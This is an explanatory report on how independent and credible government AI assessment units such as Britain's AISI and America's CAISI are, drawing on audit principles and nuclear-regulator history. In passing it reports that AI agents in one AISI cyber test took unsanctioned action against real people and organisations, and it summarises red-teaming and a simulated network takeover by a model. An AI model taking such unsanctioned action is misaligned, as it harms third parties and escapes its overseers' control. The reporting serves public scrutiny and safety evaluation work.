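# The independence and credibility of government units that assess AI risks

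## What these units do and what independence means for them

An AI assessment unit is a government body that tests AI models or studies their risks and reports its findings, whether or not it can enforce anything. Britain opened the first in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries with similar bodies three years later. The units focus on frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Where they can, they test a model before its developer releases it (pre-deployment testing), while the developer can still fix it or hold it back.

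Governments wanted such units because the developers knew far more about their products than anyone else. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology noted in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that most evaluations of the leading models that year took place inside the companies that built them, and that outsiders could not verify the results. A government unit can remedy this only if it is free to look for problems and report them, and if people outside have reason to believe its reports. Both conditions are in doubt, because most units sit inside a parent department (the ministry that houses, funds and directs them) that also promotes AI, and the British and American units see an unreleased model only when its developer agrees.

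### The units

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies, universities and the intelligence services. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023, and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but in July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved it to the Cabinet Office. Under its *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office also took charge of AI strategy and of spreading AI through the civil service.

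The American unit was also created in 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security, assesses foreign models, serves as industry's main contact point in the government, and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

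The European Commission created the EU AI Office in early 2024 as part of its own digital department. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, the Commission can demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine companies that break the rules. The Office does this work for the Commission.

The table lists the host and role of eight other units at launch. Later reorganisations may have changed some of these arrangements, as happened in Britain.

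| Country | Unit and first year | Host at launch | Role at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Guidance and test methods |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Research and testing |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Research, partly through outside institutes |
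| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory | Research and testing |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Research through partner institutions |
| France | INESIA, 2025 | Defence and security secretariat, with the enterprise directorate | Coordination of existing public laboratories |
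| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, 2025 | A network of universities and institutes | Research and international dialogue |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Testing, and support for regulators |

None of the eight units started with the legal power to make a developer hand over a model. Australia's came closest to a promise of enforcement. When it announced the institute in November 2025, the government said the new body would ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law, according to Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*. Australia's AI Safety Institute now lists milder goals, which are to test models, support the regulators who enforce the law, and work on safe development and international governance. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) planned for in-house testing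 of frontier models to begin by 30 April 2026.

### One evaluation from start to finish

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. AISI tested the model, and the public record of that test is unusually complete.

AISI has no legal power to demand a model for evaluation, so it needs the developer's agreement first. CAISI also works through voluntary agreements, which provide for assessment before and after release, joint research and, where necessary, work in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the five largest American developers had all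 signed one by May 2026.

Testers' access to models varies in depth and length. A tester may receive the product that customers will get, or a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Developers frequently give CAISI the second kind, which is useful because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of helping. Some outside testers get no access before release, some get less than a week, and a few get more than 20 working days. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their top models, so they study the models' behaviour from the outside.

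The tests fall into a few types, which the AI Safety Institute (2024) described early on. Staff run automated question sets on a model to get a broad but shallow picture of what it can do. Experts try to break its safeguards (red-teaming). Some studies compare what people can do with the model with what they can do using web search alone, and others have the model act as an agent that plans and uses tools by itself.

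The published tests of Mythos concerned hacking. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Because these challenges test single skills, AISI had also built a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

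AISI also described the limits of these results. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that Mythos can take over small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access, but not whether it could take over a well-defended one. Performance was still improving when the model reached its limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes), so an attacker with a larger token budget might get further. Mythos also failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

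Developers hear about weaknesses privately. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at AISI, told the New York Times that after his staff share a problem, the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". His team had recently broken the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Testers have to be careful about how much they tell a developer, which could train its model to pass the tests if it knew exactly what they were, but would have little reason to trust the result if it knew nothing of the method. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that the testers were still looking for the right level of disclosure. They also wanted "non-logging guarantees", promises that the developer will not record what they type into the model. The developer decides what to do with the findings. AISI gives no pass or fail and takes no responsibility for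 release decisions.

Ministers are the other audience. AISI published its Mythos findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. Two days later, two ministers cited the test in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). The letter added that, by AISI's assessment, the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, rather than the earlier figure of eight. The published evaluation doesn't include this rate. AISI's post on the speed of progress in hacking appears to have come out in May, judging by its place in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. The public therefore had the ministers' figure for some weeks without the analysis behind it.

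Publication is the last step, and it often does not happen. AISI said in 2024 that it would publish only "a select portion" of its results, and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models the public had never seen. Sometimes a politician decides whether to publish. On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to Prime Minister Burnham that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would suffice for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It appeared the next day, but if he had kept it private, nobody outside would have known to ask for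 it.

### Assessor, regulator, auditor

AISI is an assessor. It measures and reports, and others decide what to do. A regulator applies binding rules and can forbid or punish. An auditor gives an opinion on whether an organisation's accounts or conduct meet an existing standard. From the start, the British government ruled out making AISI a regulator. AISI can hardly act as an auditor yet, because it said in 2024 that the testing of advanced AI had "virtually no established standards of best practice".

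One body can both assess and regulate, as the EU AI Office does. The American car-safety agency also does both. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts it with CAISI, reporting that the agency's researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards.

The difference matters for independence. When a regulator issues a ban or a fine, the company can challenge it in court, where the regulator must defend its reasons. Because an assessor's report binds nobody, its influence depends entirely on people believing it, and nobody has much standing to complain if it is weakened or never published.

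### Independent of whom

Formal independence is the protection from interference that law or written rules give a body. Actual independence is how far the body in practice decides its work and findings without interference. A body can have much of one and little of the other. In a November 2026 report carried by ABC News, the Associated Press described CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department and said in the same sentence that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That request required no change in the law. A unit with no legal protection may have great freedom for years, but only as long as its ministers tolerate it.

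Much confusion comes from not saying whom a unit is independent of. In 2024 AISI called itself "an independent evaluator" in the same document that described it as part of a government department. The two statements are consistent because the founding paper had promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", a claim about companies that did not address independence from ministers. Kendall and Jarvis used the same narrow sense when they told businesses that the government had an "independently verified" assessment of AI capabilities.

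Companies can put pressure on a unit without saying anything, because they own the models and may decline to share the next one. Ministers control the unit's funding and its place in government, and they may want investment or calm more than they want bad news. But a unit that keeps its distance from ministers can lose influence and funding. Some people who discussed CAISI's drift towards the White House thought it might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and AISI's letter had its effect in November because the Prime Minister reads what AISI sends him. The practical question is whether a unit can keep a minister's attention and still reach its findings independently.

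Foreign governments matter most to countries that build no frontier models of their own, because a unit there could be independent of its own ministers and still test only the models that the American government allows. The White House was reported in September 2026 to have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In a letter that month, AISI said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he also conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any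 outcome".

### Credibility and capture

A unit's credibility is the extent to which a well-informed outsider has reason to believe its reports, and to be reassured when it reports no problem. Independence contributes to credibility, but so do skill and access, and a made-up example shows how they trade off. Suppose that one new model in five carries a serious hidden danger, and that a unit never raises an alarm about a harmless model. If the unit's tests catch 90% of the dangers and it reports all of those, a model that draws no alarm has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If someone suppresses half of the unit's findings, that chance rises to 12%. It is about the same, 13%, for a fully independent unit whose tests catch only 40% of the dangers.

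An alarm is fully credible in all three cases because they assume that no unit invents one. In practice, a unit with a budget to defend has some motive to exaggerate, but where the pressure is towards reassurance, an alarm is still more credible than a reassurance. This is one reason to take the Mythos finding seriously, even though it came from a unit inside a department that promoted AI. Another is that AISI gave the number of attempts and reported the test that the model failed. In 2026, AISI also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. Such disclosures help outsiders to see when a unit that lacks independence is right.

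The absence of a warning is harder to interpret. AISI does not certify any model as safe, so not issuing a warning is the closest it comes to clearing one. It may have found no problems, never tested the model, or found a problem and told only the company. The less a unit publishes, the harder it is for outsiders to tell which of these happened. By November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

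A public body is captured when it comes to serve those it is meant to check. This can happen gradually and without bribery if a unit depends on companies for models, recruits and a sense of which risks are realistic. Cooperation alone is poor evidence of capture, since helping developers repair their safeguards is part of the unit's job. A mandate that is friendly to companies is not quite the same as capture either. If CAISI opposes foreign regulation of American companies, it is following its own government's instruction, and objections should go to whoever wrote that instruction. Better evidence would be findings that are softened, or tests that never take place, when a company's interests are at stake. Outsiders can rarely observe either, so they have to look at the arrangements that make them more or less likely.

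### The Mexico Declaration as a yardstick

National audit offices have worked on those arrangements for decades. An audit office checks how a government spends public money and reports to the legislature, which means that it belongs to the state and must also embarrass it. In 2007 the offices' international organisation, INTOSAI, adopted eight principles in Mexico, building on an earlier declaration from Lima in 1977. The current text is INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), where SAI stands for "supreme audit institution". In plain words:

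1. A law spells out the office's independence in detail, and the state respects that law in practice.
2. The head serves a long, fixed term, through a process of appointment and removal that keeps the executive at a distance, and cannot face prosecution for doing the job.
3. The office has a broad mandate and chooses what to audit and how. Its staff do not grow too close to the people they audit.
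4. It has direct, timely and unrestricted access to the documents it needs.
5. It has both the right and the duty to report, at least once a year.
6. It decides what its reports contain and when they appear, and may publish them once it has delivered them to the proper authority.
7. Someone, usually the legislature, follows up on whether the audited bodies act on its recommendations.
8. It has enough money and staff, runs its own budget, and can appeal to the legislature if the executive keeps it short.

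The list is useful here because it breaks independence into parts that one can check separately, and because its first principle distinguishes formal from actual independence. It also predates the AI units, so nobody wrote it to favor or condemn them. INTOSAI conceded that no audit office met every detailed provision, so a unit that misses one is not unusual. It matters more which provisions a unit misses and whether anything makes up for them.

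The comparison is reasonable even though AISI calls itself a research organisation, because ministers present its results to the public as independent assessments and people are asked to trust it on that basis. Ministers may also need a place where scientists can speak to them frankly and in private, and much of the list would be excessive for a unit that only advised them.

The declaration still fits these units poorly in several places. It was written for the auditing of governments, so it covers the executive at length, companies very little, and foreign states that can block access not at all. An audit office asks for papers that the state already owns, whereas a unit like AISI asks a private firm for its most valuable secret. Free publication is also riskier for such a unit, because a full report might contain working instructions for an attack. And AISI lacks the natural patron that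 audit offices have in the legislature. In September 2026 Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, complained to AISI's director that the institute had left a request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date in a parliamentary recess (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026).

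## Legal basis and place in government

The first principle of the Mexico Declaration is that a law should spell out a body's independence. AISI and CAISI have no law of their own. The EU AI Office appears in the AI Act, but the Act gives the powers to the European Commission as a whole.

A founding law mainly increases the number of people who must agree before anyone can change the body. Ministers who set up a unit by announcement can rename it, move it, give it new tasks or close it by another announcement. If a legislature created the body, they usually need a new law, which takes months and a public vote by legislators. In 2022 the British Parliament passed an Act to create the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, and barred ministers from dissolving it for ten years. AISI began the next year and was overseen by the same department, but no Act protects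 it.

A law that establishes a unit may still let ministers appoint its head and give it instructions, and it may give the unit no power over companies. A promise to put a unit "on a statutory footing" can therefore mean anything from a guarantee that it will exist next year to a right to demand models from companies.

| Unit | How it began | Legal powers over developers | Who can move or redirect it |
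|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Prime minister's announcement, November 2023 | None | The prime minister |
| CAISI | Commerce Department decision after an executive order, 2023 | None | The commerce secretary or the president |
| EU AI Office | European Commission decision, January 2024 | The Commission's powers under the AI Act | The Commission, but only EU lawmakers can remove the powers |

### AISI and the promised statute

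Rishi Sunak's government announced AISI at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety and gave it the mission of preventing surprise from rapid advances in AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the details in a command paper, which ministers present to Parliament without needing a vote. AISI became a directorate of that department, so it had the same legal status as any other team of civil servants there.

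The Labour government elected in July 2024 planned to change this. That month the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2024), promised in *AI Opportunities Action Plan* that legislation would give the institute a statutory footing and "a permanent remit". In November Kyle told a Financial Times summit that the law would also make AISI an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. This would give it "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", according to Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. The law would also make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding.

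Kyle repeated the arm's-length promise to lawmakers in December. But Hersey (2024) reported in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* that developers would face no stricter safety-testing conditions than those they had already accepted. The plan would thus have made AISI permanent and secured the access developers already gave it voluntarily, without letting it stop a release. The government again promised the statutory footing in its reply to a Commons committee and said it would shortly consult on its proposals, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

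By 2025 ministers had stopped repeating the promise when Parliament asked about AISI's powers. In July an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", and did not mention AISI. In October a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, praised its research and gave the same answer about existing regulators. Both questions concerned powers over companies, so neither minister had to say whether the government had abandoned the arm's-length plan. No law followed, and in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* still described AISI as having "no statutory power".

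Two months earlier, Prime Minister Burnham had shown how easily a government can move a unit that has no statute. He abolished AISI's department on his first day in office, and the Cabinet Office fact sheet covered AISI's transfer in part of one sentence. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that MPs were still asking where the department's teams would go two weeks after the announcement. Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* argued that the department had only just recovered from the cost of being set up. At the end of November, the web page carrying AISI's letter to the Prime Minister still listed the institute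 as part of the abolished department.

The move is hard to call a demotion, because AISI now sits near the Prime Minister and its directors brief him directly, as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. But the parts of government now around it also promote AI. The Cabinet Office works on AI in the civil service, and a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is meant to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth.

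Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister credited Leung with building AISI and with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government helps companies build data centres. Leung is now AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the Taskforce. There is no evidence that holding both roles affected any of AISI's findings, and it probably helped AISI to be heard. But it means that AISI's separation from the government's growth policy depends on individuals' judgement.

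### CAISI and the White House

CAISI grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. President Trump repealed the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The unit continued inside NIST, whose own statute protects the agency but not the agenda of its small AI unit.

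In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the unit's name and emphasis in a written statement. He complained that officials had used regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the unit's main role as largely unchanged. The episode is good evidence that a minister can easily redirect the unit, though only weak evidence that the change did harm.

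The reporting line began to shift in 2026. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, reported that in about April Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI, Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. In June Trump signed an executive order on model testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A national-security memo from the same period left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

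In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. The Associated Press account, which ABC News carried on 8 November, cited two former government officials for the informal reporting request. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The account may well describe the same arrangement, but it did not name the office or describe a formal transfer.

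Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House would politicize decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that someone might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts".

The counterargument that closeness to the president could bring prominence and money has some merit, because distance had not helped CAISI much. When the administration restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the decision came out of a contest between people with access to the president, and that the tests had little effect on it. It adds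 that nobody in the government or the companies is "legally obliged to listen" to CAISI.

Still, events since April support the critics. Cairncross, one of the two officials invited to help manage CAISI, was also among those who told it in June to stop publishing its assessments. This does not prove that anyone has altered a finding, and the officials cited national security rather than the industry's wishes. But because the reporting line is informal, if a White House official asked for a softer conclusion, there might be no written instruction for Congress to request.

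In early October, Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. It reports to Trump and to the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the administration's "AI czar", and three other senior officials, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that its task is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World". When the Associated Press asked specific questions about CAISI, the White House did not answer them and pointed to the Force. No public document places CAISI under the Force, but if it were moved there, it would answer to officials whose stated job is to maintain American leadership in AI.

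CAISI's present parent, the Commerce Department, also promotes the AI industry. In March 2026 it opened a National AI Center in San Francisco to help American AI companies sell abroad, and by July the center was also introducing them to federal buyers (Smith, 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*). The department also formally blocked Mythos and Fable. A damaging finding from CAISI may therefore require the department to restrict a product it has been helping to sell.

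### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has much stronger legal powers than the units in London and Washington. The Commission created the Office by a decision, and with another decision could merge it, rename it or move it out of the digital department. But the AI Act requires the Commission to supervise general-purpose models, and it would keep that duty whatever happened to the Office. To end the duty, the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to amend the Act. In London or Washington, by contrast, the government could end the testing by closing the unit.

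The law protects the AI Office less from the European Commission, which it is part of, than from national governments. The AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce other parts of it to work "independently, impartially and without bias", but has no equivalent clause for the Office. The Office's staff are ordinary Commission officials who answer to a director-general, who in turn answers to a commissioner. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which gives the Office good formal protection from member states. It has little protection from the Commission's own ambitions, which include making Europe a strong producer of AI. The Office itself has units that support AI research and encourage businesses to adopt AI, so the same director oversees both promotion and enforcement.

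### The Atomic Energy Commission

The best-documented attempt to have one agency both promote and regulate an industry is in nuclear power. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to run the weapons programme. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from its hazards. This seemed sensible at the time, since there was hardly any industry to regulate and the AEC employed most of the people who understood reactors.

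The conflict showed within two years. Utilities wanted to build an experimental fast reactor, Fermi 1, between Detroit and Toledo. In 1956 the AEC's own advisory committee of safety experts concluded that nobody yet knew enough to be confident the reactor would be safe at that site. The AEC, which was eager to see private reactors built, granted a construction permit anyway and declined to publish the committee's report. One of its commissioners told Congress about the committee's doubts. In 1957 Congress established the committee by statute and required it to publish its reports on licence applications. Fermi 1 had a partial fuel meltdown in 1966 but released little radiation.

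By the late 1960s companies were ordering much larger reactors, and regulators at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) needed to know whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheated core. But the division that developed new reactors controlled the money for safety experiments, and its priority was a future type of reactor, the breeder. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2010), by J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, historians at the AEC's successor agency, describes the resulting friction. When small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971 suggested that the water might not reach the core, the AEC issued interim rules. It had to defend them in public hearings from 1972 into 1973, where some of its own experts expressed doubts.

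Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The act gave the AEC's development work to a new energy research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The motives included distrust of the AEC and President Nixon's wish, prompted by the oil crisis, for a body that would license nuclear plants faster.

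The split gave regulators commissioners with fixed terms, a separate budget and their own research office, so they no longer had to ask the developers for safety experiments. But the NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory employees, rules and licences. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and its operators cut back the emergency cooling. A similar sequence had begun at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, without serious damage, and the NRC had not made sure that other operators learned from it. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it neglected the safety of existing ones, and saw traces of the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" in its work.

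Kemeny's commission thought that nobody was in charge, so it asked for a single administrator inside the executive branch to replace the five commissioners, rather than for more distance from the president. The separation has not proved permanent. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. The next year Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and dismissed one of its commissioners.

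### Japan's nuclear safety agency

Japan set up its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in 2001, more than a quarter of a century after the American split, inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power at home and abroad. Officials rotated between NISA and the rest of the ministry, so an inspector's next post could be in the branch that promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to double-check NISA's work from the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, but it could only advise.

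A review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited in 2007 and accepted that NISA was in effect independent of the ministry's energy branch, but suggested that the law could make this clearer. That same year, NISA asked a utility, Chubu Electric, to have people ask favourable questions at a public meeting about nuclear fuel. The request became public only in 2011, after the accident.

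NISA's handling of the tsunami risk at Fukushima Daiichi showed how the arrangement affected safety. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had designed for waves of about six metres. By 2006 both TEPCO and NISA knew that a wave reaching the plant's grounds, ten metres above sea level, could cut off all electric power. In 2009 a geologist told a government panel that a giant tsunami had struck that coast in 869, but NISA did not require new defences. TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that waves there could exceed 15 metres, but gave NISA the figure only on 7 March 2011. Four days later a wave of roughly that height flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

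The Japanese parliament appointed a commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a professor of medicine, to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident. In 2012 the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that TEPCO's greater technical knowledge let the company in effect steer its regulator. This weakness had little to do with which ministry housed NISA, the nuclear regulator, because a regulator placed elsewhere in government could have had it too.

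The government replaced both bodies in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five members with parliament's consent, and a "no-return rule" restricts staff from going back to ministries that promote nuclear power. Although most of its first staff came from NISA, the authority made operators meet stricter standards before restarting their reactors. In 2024 it rejected a restart for the first time, because of a possible active fault under the Tsuruga plant.

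But pressure from the industry ministry continued. In late 2022 it emerged that officials of the authority's secretariat had met privately with ministry officials about letting reactors run for more than 60 years, before the authority's members had discussed the matter. The members approved the change in February 2023 by four votes to one. The dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, objected that the change did not improve safety, and the authority's separation from the ministry at least put this disagreement on the public record.

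Both nuclear cases are subject to selection bias, because regulators that failed attract more study than any that may have sat inside a promoting ministry for decades without an accident. The nuclear regulators could also refuse a licence, whereas AISI and CAISI can only report. The cases still show how a parent body with a conflict of interest can do damage without anyone falsifying a result. In America the developers underfunded a line of research, and in Japan officials put off dealing with a known risk. An AI unit could fail in either way even if every report it published was accurate.

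### Whether law makes bodies independent

Political scientists have tried to measure the effect of law on larger samples, using a method borrowed from studies of central banks. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, scored the legal independence of central banks in up to 72 countries. More legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the rate at which governments replaced central bank governors was a better predictor. Legal independence seems to have mattered mainly where governments usually obeyed the law.

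Fabrizio Gilardi adapted the scoring to regulators in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (2002), which covered 33 regulators in seven European countries. His index has five parts: the status of the head, the status of the board, relations with government and parliament, control of money and organisation, and the extent of the body's regulatory powers. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, so a head with a term of more than eight years scores 1 and one with no fixed term scores 0. Gilardi averages the answers within each part and then averages the parts. AISI and CAISI would score close to zero because no law sets out any of these matters for them.

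Gilardi found that governments gave regulators more legal independence where they most needed investors to trust their promises, as in newly opened markets for telephones or electricity. If governments grant independence where they already intend to respect it, any later comparison may mistake the effect of that intention for the effect of the law.

The index measures only formal independence. Martino Maggetti's *De facto independence after delegation* (2007) compared formal independence with practice at 16 regulators in Western Europe, using questionnaires to score how far each acted independently of politicians and of the companies it regulated. Formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Combinations of other conditions explained independence in practice better, including the regulator's age, its membership of European networks of regulators,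 and the number of political actors who could block a change in the law.

Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop reached a more favourable result in *Shall the law set them free?* (2013), finding that regulators with more legal protection were on average more independent in practice. The strength of the rule of law and the number of political actors able to block changes also mattered. They used a larger sample and inferred actual independence from the turnover of agency heads, since a head who leaves whenever the government changes is probably not independent of it.

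The two findings are compatible. Maggetti asked whether legal independence is necessary or sufficient for actual independence, and a factor can be neither and still make actual independence more likely. The measures also differ, because turnover reflects pressure from politicians but is a poor measure of closeness to companies, which Maggetti also examined. His sample of 16 is small, and questionnaire results depend on how candidly people describe their own freedom.

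When the law stops ministers from giving a regulator orders, they may also respond by appointing political allies to run it. In *Credibility Versus Control* (2015), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined more than 700 senior appointments at over 100 regulators in 16 West European countries. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed when the regulator had more formal independence.

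All of these studies concern central banks or regulators, which issue decisions that outsiders can see. None includes a body that only tests and reports, so applying their findings to AISI or CAISI is an extrapolation. The law may matter more for such a body, because outsiders would find it harder to notice that it had lost its independence.

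## Who decides what is tested

The simplest way to control what an assessment unit reports is to choose what it tests. A minister who alters a finding risks an objection or a leak from staff who know the original. If the unit never runs the test, there is no finding to leak, and every report it does publish can still be accurate. Choosing what to test involves more than choosing a topic, because the result also depends on which models the unit compares, which tasks it gives them and which number it reports first.

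In Britain and America, ministers made the broadest choices about what to test. In 2025, each government renamed its unit and redirected its work.

### From safety to security in Britain

When Rishi Sunak set up AISI in 2023, he said it would explore every risk "from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, dropped the social harms, and his department said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (McKeon, 2025) reported that the renamed institute would concentrate on crime and national security and open a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

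Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work "won't change". His written statement to Parliament said the new name better matched the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said much the same. If they were right, AISI had already let half of Sunak's promise lapse, and the renaming made this official. Kyle (2025) assured the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, covered bias. But that programme supports the development of remedies, which is different from testing frontier models and reporting the results.

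In the same letter, Kyle wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to lead in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. This widened AISI's work, so ministerial direction does not always mean less scrutiny. Kyle also continued to acknowledge the more speculative dangers, citing a warning that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the AI industry, objected for reasons other than the loss of bias as a topic. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, welcomed signs that AISI might examine the use of frontier models in defence, but warned that "under the banner of security" it might give the models "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and clear them before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluation insulated from partnerships with industry. On the day of the renaming,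 the government had also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The worry about superficial scrutiny looks weaker now, because AISI's test of Mythos was hardly superficial and AISI clears no model for use. The worry about industry partnerships looks no weaker, since AISI still needs the companies' consent.

### The American mandate

In November 2023, the Commerce Department gave its unit the broad task of helping to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, working on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and providing places to study emerging risks and known harms.

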